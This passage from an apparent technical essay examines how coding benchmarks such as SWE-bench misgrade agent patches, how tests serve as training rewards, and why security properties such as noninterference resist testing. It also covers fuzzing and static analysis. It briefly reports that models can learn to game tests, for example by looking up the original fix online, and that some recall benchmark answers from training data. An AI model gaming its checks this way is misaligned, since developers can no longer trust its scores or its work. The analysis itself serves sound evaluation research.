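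Passing the tests is weaker evidence that code is correct when the code came from such a search, partly because most candidates in a blind search are wrong. Suppose a repair system tries 10,000 changes, one of which is correct, and only 1% of the wrong ones pass the tests. About 100 wrong changes pass along with the correct one, so a patch that passes has about a 1% chance of being correct. Many repair systems also use the test results to choose what to try next, so later wrong candidates are more likely to pass. By contrast, someone who writes `leap_a` without knowing about the test for 1900 has no reason to add an exception for that year.

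Coding agents don't search blindly for patches, and on the best-known benchmark they never see the tests that grade them. A pass there should therefore be stronger evidence that a patch is correct than a pass by a repair system.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and submits a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests:

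- Tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, which check that the patch resolves the issue.
- Regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix.

The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes. Most research uses one of two subsets, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) or SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

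The first group of tests usually comes from the pull request that fixed the issue. Its author wrote them to check that patch, with the code in view, and had no reason to consider the mistakes someone else might make on the same task.

A task from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts, shows the result. The issue asked for a function that fits a curve through points (*x*, *y*) to cope with missing values. One agent's patch began like this, in simplified form:

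```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("x and y differ in length")
```

`dropna` removes missing values. The project's test used only rows in which both values were missing. The patch removes those rows correctly, so it passed the test. If a row has *y* but no *x*, the two lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error, even though the issue was about handling missing values.

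Some inputs cause a worse failure, without any error message. With the rows (1, 2), (2, missing), (missing, 6) and (4, 8), dropping missing values from *x* and *y* separately leaves 1, 2, 4 for *x* and 2, 6, 8 for *y*. The lengths match, so the function fits a curve through (1, 2), (2, 6) and (4, 8), even though (2, 6) isn't in the data. A correct patch drops every row that lacks either value, which takes less code than the wrong one.

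### What stronger tests found

The seaborn patch comes from *UTBoost*, in which Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench. They ran these on the reference fix and on the agents' patches, and two of the researchers examined the tests and patches wherever the results differed. They found the original tests inadequate for 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%).

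These percentages cover only the tasks with inadequate tests, though they are sometimes taken as error rates for the whole benchmark. The corrections had a small effect on overall scores, with the leading agent on Verified dropping from 55.0% to 53.6%. Part of the correction came from fixing a bug in SWE-bench's grader, not from changing the tests. The grader reads test results from a log, and it misread the names of tests whose output ran over two lines. As a result, it had counted 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified as passing.

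A year later, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), a group with the same lead author, tested patches much more thoroughly in *SWE-ABS*. For each reference fix, they first had GPT-5 write tests for related code that the existing tests didn't run. They then had it introduce bugs into the fix that still passed every test, much as in mutation testing, and write more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches by the 30 leading agents on Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

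The tests from UTBoost rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. So a low count of wrong patches may only reflect weak tests, and even 19.8% could be too low. It could also be too high, because stricter tests can reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where their new tests required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Without strengthened tests for those 53 tasks, there are 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

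They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error:

| Error | Patches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix (handles the main case and misses others) | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Boundary violation | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Few of these are slips that a compiler or a quick look would catch. The seaborn patch would probably count as an incomplete fix.

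Some of the rejections are debatable. One task asked for Django's PostgreSQL client to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The reference fix converts the password with `str()`, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, so they crash if a developer has set the password to a number such as 12345. The original test used only the password `secret`. Yu and colleagues count all 25 patches as wrong, but the task, as they summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Maintainers might disagree about whether testing a numeric password catches a real bug or adds a requirement nobody asked for.

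Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a newer benchmark whose tasks require larger changes and cover several programming languages. On a sample of 150 of those tasks, stronger tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### Correct patches that fail

Test suites also reject correct patches. In the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI studied 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

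- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The agent has to make a diagram-drawing feature read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue the agent is given. An agent that puts the same logic in a function with another name fails before any test of the feature runs. Another task is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The agent gets a description of only one, but has to fix all three to pass.

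The 59.4% applies to tasks that a model kept failing, where one would expect to find unfair tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave almost no room for honest improvement.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the idea that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, which it had evidently learned from training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for certain tasks. A test that requires an unstated detail therefore rejects good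 work unless the model has already seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

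Most of the flaws again made it hard for a correct patch to pass: overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, and descriptions that pointed toward the wrong behavior. Tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Without these, 23–25% of tasks had flaws that might make a correct patch fail. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 75–77%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so some must have guessed the missing details or remembered them.

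Neither OpenAI's audits nor the work on stronger tests shows whether false rejections or false acceptances are the bigger problem, because each was set up to find mainly one kind of error. OpenAI's first audit started from tasks that a model kept failing, and its second used records of failed attempts to help flag suspicious tasks. A wrong patch that passes a weak test leaves no failed attempt to investigate. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, so they could find only false acceptances among the agents' patches. They also counted a task as having weak tests if even one passing patch failed a new test, which was true of 251 of the 500 tasks in Verified and a comparable share of their SWE-Bench Pro sample. OpenAI's reviewers applied a higher bar, since they were looking for tasks too flawed to use.

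Both errors can affect the same task. The SymPy tests could reject a correct fix for the bug in the description and still accept a patch that handles only the examples in the tests. The score alone doesn't show how much the two errors cancel out. Even if they cancel out on average, a weaker agent can still rank first.

### Correct patches that maintainers would reject

A project may also turn down a patch that works. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models, much as they normally would. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

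The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Standards change over the years, and two maintainers can disagree about the same code, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score was 50%. After this adjustment, the scores based on maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

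The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The maintainers accepted about the same share of patches from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many failures moved from the worst category, failing the tests, to the mildest, poor code quality. A benchmark based only on tests would have shown a large improvement. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

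The experiment doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor reads the maintainer's comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and their instructions to ignore missing tests favored the models. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current agents.

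The maintainers also looked at a few patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one case. The sample is small, but these issues weren't chosen for being hard to solve, unlike the ones in OpenAI's audit. The result suggests that false rejections were uncommon on ordinary tasks and concentrated among the tasks that models kept failing.

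### Grading for what a maintainer would merge

Having a maintainer read every patch is too slow for a benchmark that compares dozens of models. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, describe an attempt to write down the maintainers' judgment in advance. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined the criteria that a patch must meet. The grader combines several kinds of check:

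| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests; on complex tasks, an AI model first adapts names and similar details so that the tests fit the patch |
| Existing behavior still works, and the code meets the project's formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
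| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits which files and how many lines it may change |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | An AI model reviews the patch against a written criterion |

Adapting the tests would solve the problem in the pylint task, since the grader could replace `get_annotation` with whatever name the agent had chosen. But the result then depends on an AI model editing the tests correctly. To check for both false acceptances and false rejections, each task's author tries to get a bad patch past the grader, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether it passes. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describes it in one place as a reduction in false acceptances and in another as a reduction in both kinds of error.

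Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero. A patch that meets all the blocking criteria gets a weighted score that also counts less important aspects of quality.

One of the tasks shows how a patch that works can score zero. The task was to print every warning in the project's code with a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line with `LOG_WARNING()` and sent the others directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the new function, so no test of the program's current behavior can detect the difference. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear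 on the screen.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and added 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern what the company calls thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent has to fix both. At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Kimi K3 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

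These scores are averages, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero and any other patch scores at most 100%, so the average can't be higher than the share of patches that meet every blocking criterion. Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%, so it met them all in at least that share of its attempts, and perhaps considerably more.

FrontierCode deliberately grades agents on requirements that the request doesn't state, which OpenAI counted as a flaw in other benchmarks. The difference is supposed to be that an agent can infer these requirements from the code and the project's habits, whereas nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`. That distinction is reasonable, since human contributors have to make the same inferences, but in many cases it is a matter of opinion, and FrontierCode uses the opinion of the maintainer who wrote the task.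 Even merged code turned out to be an unreliable standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, and in one case an AI agent checking the tasks found a vulnerability in the merged code.

### Tests as training rewards

Besides distorting benchmark rankings, faulty tests can change how a model writes code if they are used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in the rewarded attempts more likely. Passing a test suite is a common reward for coding tasks because a machine can check it easily. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains that a suite that accepts a bad patch rewards the model for writing it, while one that rejects a good patch penalizes the model.

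The team builds its training tasks automatically from pull requests on GitHub. Its software checks that the tests for each task fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, but this doesn't ensure that the tests match the instructions. Some instructions were a few words long, and some referred to private discussions in the workplace chat program Slack that the model couldn't read. Some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

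To filter out such tasks, the team had an AI agent examine each one and compared its judgments with those of human annotators. The agent was good at recognizing unclear instructions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) between 91 and 95 out of 100. It did worse at deciding whether the tests matched the instructions, scoring between 75 and 81, because it had to work out from the code what the tests covered. Tasks that the model never solved were more often defective than tasks it usually solved, so a low success rate was partly a sign of bad tasks. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, but results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

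Training against tests resembles the old repair systems' search, but it adjusts the model itself. An agent that never sees the tests for its current task may still have learned habits that happened to satisfy thousands of similar test suites. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why so many wrong patches handle only the obvious case. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and people in a hurry write incomplete fixes too. Models can also learn to game the tests deliberately, for instance by looking up the original fix online.

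The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. Iyengar similarly found that wrong programs got past a check more often when they came from stronger models. The team also argues that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Its experiments support the narrower claim that better checks produce better models, but they don't compare the difficulty of checking a patch with that of writing it.

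The team considers the person who asked for a program its most reliable judge. It collected about 125,000 conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply the engineers sent after their initial request. Only 3.5% of the replies expressed approval, while 20.0% expressed dissatisfaction, most often because the code didn't work or the assistant had misunderstood the request. The other 76.6% were neutral. An engineer who moves on to the next request may be satisfied, or may not have found the mistake yet.

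## Why security properties resist testing

`read_user_file` lets Alice read Bob's notes, but it passes any test suite based on the developer's request. Testing is a poor way to find such flaws because the requirement forbids a behavior and specifies no expected output, and because attackers choose the inputs. Some security requirements are even harder to test because no single run can violate them.

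### A ban has no expected output

A developer can turn "Alice can open `notes.txt`" into a test with one input and one right output. But "Alice can't open anyone else's files" covers an enormous number of inputs, and an error, an empty page or a refusal message would be acceptable for each. The tester has to guess which inputs might break the rule, so the hard part of finding a bug is thinking of an input like `../bob/notes.txt`.

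The tester also has to know who may read what. Goguen and Meseguer argue in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) that this depends on the organization that uses the system. Their four steps are finding out what the user community needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. If Alice is Bob's manager, the company may want her to read his notes, and in that case the same run of `read_user_file` is correct.

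This difficulty goes away once somebody writes the rule down. An assertion like the earlier one for `read_user_file` lets a machine check the ban on every run. Ordinary features have unwritten requirements too, as the missing values in the seaborn patch showed.

### Attackers choose the input

Suppose a web service returns another customer's data on one request in a billion. If honest users send 1,000 effectively random requests a day, the first failure comes after about 2,700 years on average. An attacker who can read the source code may find a failing request in an afternoon, and can then repeat it at will. An attacker who sends 10,000 random requests a second needs about 28 hours on average. By the rule of three, three billion random tests without a failure would support an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate, but either attacker could still exploit a service with that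 failure rate.

Whether a rare failure is a security problem depends on how much work it takes to find an input that triggers it, and random testing doesn't measure that. A random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds once in 2^128 attempts, and trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^19 years. A 128-bit master password that a programmer left in the source code is just as rare among random inputs, but anyone who reads the code can use it.

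### What a single run can show

Both difficulties concern failures that a single run would reveal, given the right input and a written rule. Some requirements are different, and defining a run helps explain why.

An execution trace is the sequence of states a program goes through in one run, where a state is the content of its memory at one moment. If the run ends, the trace repeats the last state forever, so every trace is infinite. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if all the program's traces are in the set. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because one can judge each run separately.

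Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give exact definitions of two kinds of trace property:

- A safety property forbids a "bad thing". If a trace violates the property *P*, it has a finite beginning *α* after which no continuation *β* can help: *αβ* is outside *P* for every *β*.
- A liveness property requires a "good thing" to happen eventually. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still turn out well: for every finite beginning *α* there is a continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*.

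"Alice never receives Bob's file" is a safety property, and "every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every trace property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. For a sorting function, the safety part is "if it finishes, the list is in order" and the liveness part is "it finishes".

A test stops after finitely many steps, so it can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. An answer that hasn't arrived after an hour may still arrive a minute later. Testers get around this by setting a deadline, since "every request gets an answer within five seconds" is a safety property.

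### A leak that no single run contains

Suppose a clinic has a screen in its waiting room that tells each patient where to go, and this function chooses the message:

```python
def show_room(infected):      # secret input
    if infected:
        return "Room 2"       # public output
    return "Room 1"
```

The clinic wants to keep the other people in the waiting room from learning who has an infection. Neither message mentions an infection, so each run looks harmless on its own. Comparing a run for an infected patient with a run for a healthy one reveals the leak, because only the secret has changed and the screen is different. Anyone who learns how the clinic assigns rooms can tell from the screen whether a patient is infected.

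The function violates a requirement that Goguen and Meseguer named noninterference: what one group of users does must have no effect on what another group can see. For a program *M* with a secret input *h* and a public input *l*, this means that

*M*(*h*, *l*) = *M*(*h*′, *l*) for all secrets *h* and *h*′ and every public input *l*

No trace property is equivalent to this. A program that always returns "Room 1" is secure, and so is one that always returns "Room 2". The first has a run in which a healthy patient goes to Room 1, and the second has a run in which an infected patient goes to Room 2. A trace property that accepts both programs must contain both runs. Those are the only two runs of the leaky program, `show_room`, so the property accepts it too.

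In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider introduced a broader concept for such requirements, the hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. Each set of traces represents a whole program, so a hyperproperty amounts to a list of acceptable programs. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

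Hyperproperties also make it risky to change code that is already secure. A patch that only removes some of a program's possible behaviors can't break a trace property, because the remaining traces were all acceptable before. Clarkson and Schneider give an example where such a patch breaks a hyperproperty. A program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a patch removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* similarly warns that standard methods for developing a program step by step tend not to preserve security properties.

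### Turning two runs into one

Two runs are enough to refute noninterference, which makes it an example of what researchers call 2-safety. A technique called self-composition turns the comparison into a check on one larger program. It runs two copies of the original with separate variables, the same public input and different secrets:

```python
def check_no_leak(public, secret1, secret2):
    assert program(public, secret1) == program(public, secret2)
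```

`show_room` has no public input, and the check fails whenever one secret is `True` and the other `False`. "The assertion never fails" is an ordinary safety property of the larger program, so a tester can try it on random inputs, and a tool that analyzes code without running it can try to prove it. Clarkson and Schneider show that, for any fixed number *k*, if *k* traces are always enough to refute a requirement, the requirement is equivalent to a safety property of *k* copies running side by side. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies self-composition in a logic that engineers already use to check industrial system designs.

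This is the same idea as metamorphic testing, which also checks a relation between two runs. The disadvantage is that there are far more pairs of secrets than single secrets. A ten-digit number has 10^10 possible values but about 5 × 10^19 pairs of values.

Running time can reveal a secret even if the output doesn't. A simple password check compares a guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It rejects the guess `apple` whether the password is `apron` or `melon`, but it makes three comparisons for `apron` and one for `melon`. An attacker who can measure the difference in time can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, repeated to average out noise, instead of up to 209 billion.

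Self-composition can detect this leak if the running time counts as part of the public output. DifFuzz runs a program on the same public input with two different secrets and searches for inputs that make the difference in running time as large as possible. A large difference doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit it, and the search may have missed a larger one. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates from the differences observed so far to the largest one that might exist, with the kind of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods.

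### When no number of runs is enough

Noninterference is too strict for a login page, which has to reveal whether a password is right. A more sensible requirement is that the page reveals only a little. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) studies several ways to measure how much a program reveals, including Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits.

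Suppose a password has four equally likely values, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and an attacker makes one guess on a login page. With probability 1/4 the guess is right and no uncertainty remains. With probability 3/4 it's wrong and three values remain, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the login page leaks 0.81 bits, compared with 2 bits for a program that prints the password.

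Suppose a program must leak at most one bit, and a tester has watched it print 1,000 different 64-bit secrets in 1,000 runs. The program may print every secret, which would leak all 64 bits. Or it may print only those 1,000 and output zero for all others. Its average leak would then be about 3.5 × 10^−15 bits, because a random secret is almost never one of the 1,000. The runs are consistent with both programs, so the runs don't refute the requirement.

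In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012), Yasuoka and Terauchi conclude that, under this definition, no finite set of runs can refute such a limit for programs in general. Given any such set, one can construct a program that has those runs and leaks as little as one likes. For a secret of known length, running the program on every value settles the question, but a 64-bit secret has 1.8 × 10^19 values.

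The result depends on the definition of a leak. Channel capacity assumes the distribution of secrets that makes the leak largest. For a deterministic program, it equals the logarithm of the number of different outputs that one public input can produce. A 3-bit limit allows eight outputs, so nine runs that give nine different outputs from the same public input show that the program exceeds it. Showing that a program exceeds a 20-bit limit takes more than a million runs. By this measure, the program that prints only 1,000 secrets leaks about 10 bits.

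### What fuzzing finds

Despite these obstacles, security testing finds many bugs. By 2020, Google's fuzzers had found about 16,000 in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) ran two fuzzers on programs from the Ubuntu operating system, for three days each on 30 processors, and found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. Many bugs aren't vulnerabilities, but these numbers suggest that testing is still useful for security.

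Fuzzing works partly because testers, like attackers, can use a program's code to guide their inputs instead of relying on chance alone. A program that reads images rejects nearly all random data at its first check. Adaptive (gray-box) fuzzers start from sample inputs and build on those that reach new code, so they gradually get deeper into the program. White-box fuzzers, as Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing*, collect the conditions along a path through the code and have a solver compute an input that meets them. Such a tool can find a master password in the source code that random inputs would almost never match.

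The other reason is that sanitizers make some forbidden behavior visible. If a C program reads past the end of an array, it often continues with whatever data it finds there. A sanitizer inserts checks into the program, such as before each memory access, and stops the program when one fails, which the fuzzer detects as a crash. This works without any knowledge of the program's purpose because the same memory safety rules apply to every program. It must not access memory outside an object's bounds or after the object's lifetime has ended.

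Sanitizers can catch some leaks without comparing runs. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The bug made OpenSSL read past the end of a block of memory, which a sanitizer can detect.

### The cost of the next vulnerability

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of vulnerabilities found increases with computing power, using more than four processor-years of data from two gray-box fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With the same fuzzer and the same amount of time, finding linearly more vulnerabilities took exponentially more machines. For example, each new vulnerability might require doubling the number of machines. But twice as many machines could find the same vulnerabilities in half the time.

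They illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding bugs after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines. It then runs the same fuzzers for a month on 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same setup but 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

A simple model explains the pattern. If a random input triggers vulnerability *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of vulnerabilities found after *n* inputs is

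*S*(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*]

If a program has four vulnerabilities that each input triggers with probabilities of 10^−6, 10^−7, 10^−8 and 10^−9, then after ten million inputs the fuzzer has almost certainly found the most common one, and its chances of having found the others are 63%, 10% and 1%. On average it has found about 1.7 of the four. After 100 million inputs the average is 2.7, so ten times as many inputs have found only one more. This happens because the vulnerabilities differ so widely in rarity. If they were all about equally rare, a fuzzer that found one would soon find the rest.

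Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of using hundreds of machines instead of running the fuzzers on them. They divided the times in their recordings by the number of machines, so "64 machines for 45 minutes" means one machine for 48 hours. The result about finding known bugs faster therefore follows from the calculation itself, while the exponential growth in machines needed for new discoveries is a real finding about how discoveries slow down. The method also ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, which would increase the number needed for new discoveries. Most of the data concerns code coverage, and they could count vulnerabilities directly on only 25 programs. Coverage doesn't always follow the exponential rule either. For the library libxml2 it unexpectedly sped up late in the run, and for some other programs it grew even more slowly than the rule predicts. But *Large-Scale Empirical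 Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which coverage similarly grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

The rule applies to one fuzzer and one unchanging program, and newer results show that both conditions matter. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that uses a language model to test compilers. It was still finding new failures in GCC at the end of a 24-hour run, by which time Fuzz4All, an older fuzzer, had leveled off. The two fuzzers it was compared with missed many of the failures it found. An attacker with a new method, including the AI models that now search for vulnerabilities, may therefore easily find what the defender's fuzzer would have needed enormous computing power to reach.

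Programs also gain new bugs as they change. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) examined Syzbot, a system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, and found that most of the bugs Syzbot discovered in 2022 dated from that year. Many programs have had little fuzzing, so their common bugs are still there. *Fuzzing at Scale* predicted that longer runs on the Ubuntu programs would find many more bugs. It left out programs that Google already fuzzes, because a few days of fuzzing on the project's own server seemed very unlikely to find anything new.

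### Vulnerabilities that don't look like failures

A fuzzer that detects only crashes can't find a missing authorization check, even though a single run is enough to reveal one. Clarkson and Schneider define access control as a trace property in which every operation must agree with a table of who may do what to which object. That table is different for each program, and often nobody has written it down, so a general-purpose sanitizer can't check operations against it.

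A team that writes the table down can automate much of the work. A script can log in as Alice, request each of Bob's documents under many spellings of its path, and report any it receives. Rules about money also need to be written down and tested this way. A shop's program can accept a coupon twice or refund more than the customer paid without producing an error, and only someone who knows the shop's rules can tell that anything is wrong.

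Other vulnerabilities depend on events that the fuzzer can't produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find that flaw, but an attacker holding the phone can expose it by letting the battery run down.

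## Static analysis: soundness, completeness and false alarms

A static analyzer examines source code without running it, so it can check the code that handles a low battery even when the battery is full. A fuzzer, by contrast, can find a flaw only by triggering it. The simplest static analyzers search for suspicious text. Flawfinder, for example, looks for calls to C functions that have often caused vulnerabilities. More advanced ones work out which values a variable can have or where data can travel. A compiler's type checker is also a static analyzer.

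### Why no analyzer is perfect

An ideal analyzer would always finish, certify every program that lacks a given defect and reject every program that has it. In the 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such analyzer can exist for any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, such as never sending Alice one of Bob's files. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

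If somebody had a perfect analyzer for the property about Bob's files, they could use it to determine whether any given program *P* ever finishes. They would write a new program that runs *P* in isolation, discards its output and then sends Alice Bob's notes. The new program is safe exactly when *P* never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program finishes, so a perfect analyzer for this property cannot exist.

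An analyzer can make two kinds of mistake, so there are two definitions:

- An analyzer is sound if it never certifies code that has the defect.
- It is complete if it certifies all code that lacks the defect, which means it raises no false alarms.

By Rice's theorem, an analyzer that always finishes can't be both sound and complete. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an analyzer that rejects every program is sound and one that certifies every program is complete. The theorem doesn't limit how often an analyzer is right about the programs people write. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but far too many to check one by one.

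Developers of bug finders sometimes swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete", because a bug finder is meant to show that code has a bug, not that it lacks one. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that a "sound" dynamic analysis, which runs the program, typically warns only of true bugs, while a "sound" static analysis catches all of them. Smaragdakis also writes in lecture slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes static analyzers as giving up completeness and missing many real bugs, using "completeness" for what is defined above as soundness.

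### An array index in a loop

This C code sets the ten elements of an array, `a[0]` to `a[9]`, to zero:

```c
int a[10];
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

Writing to `a[10]` would overwrite whatever comes after the array in memory. Interval analysis can show that this never happens. It replaces the value of each variable with a range that contains every value the variable could have:

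1. Before the first round, `i` is 0, so its range is [0, 0].
2. After one round the range is [0, 1], and after two it is [0, 2]. Following a long loop this way could take forever, so the analyzer jumps ahead to [0, ∞). This step is called widening.
3. The program enters the loop body only if `i < 10`, so the range inside the body is [0, 9].
4. Each round adds 1, which gives [1, 10]. Together with the starting value, the range at the loop's test is [0, 10], and this replaces [0, ∞).
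5. The array has positions 0 to 9 and the range inside the body is [0, 9], so the analyzer certifies the loop.

If the programmer had written `i <= 10`, the range inside the body would be [0, 10], and the analyzer would correctly report an error. Now consider a loop that fills the same array backwards:

```c
for (int i = 0, j = 9; i < 10; i++, j--)
    a[j] = 0;
```

This is harmless, because `j` runs from 9 down to 0. But the analyzer's range for `j` starts at [9, 9], grows to [8, 9] and [7, 9], and widening extends it to (−∞, 9]. The loop's test limits only `i`, so nothing restores the lower end of the range. The analyzer therefore raises a false alarm that the program may write to memory before the array.

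A person can see that `i + j` is always 9. Interval analysis keeps a separate range for each variable, so it loses that relation. Some analyses track relations between variables and would certify this loop, but they need more time and memory. Interval analysis is overcautious here but still sound, because each range contains every value its variable can have.

### A file name on its way to `open`

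Taint analysis tracks how untrusted data moves through a program. Its rules list sources, where this data enters the program, and sinks, where it can do harm. Suppose the rules list web requests as a source and Python's `open` as a sink. In `read_user_file`, `name` comes from a request, so the analyzer marks it as tainted. The next line joins `name` to other text to make `path`, so `path` is tainted too. When `path` reaches `open`, the analyzer raises a correct alarm. It doesn't mark `user`, which the site sets after login.

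Suppose the developer repairs the function with `safe_path`, from the company's own library:

```python
def read_user_file(user, name):
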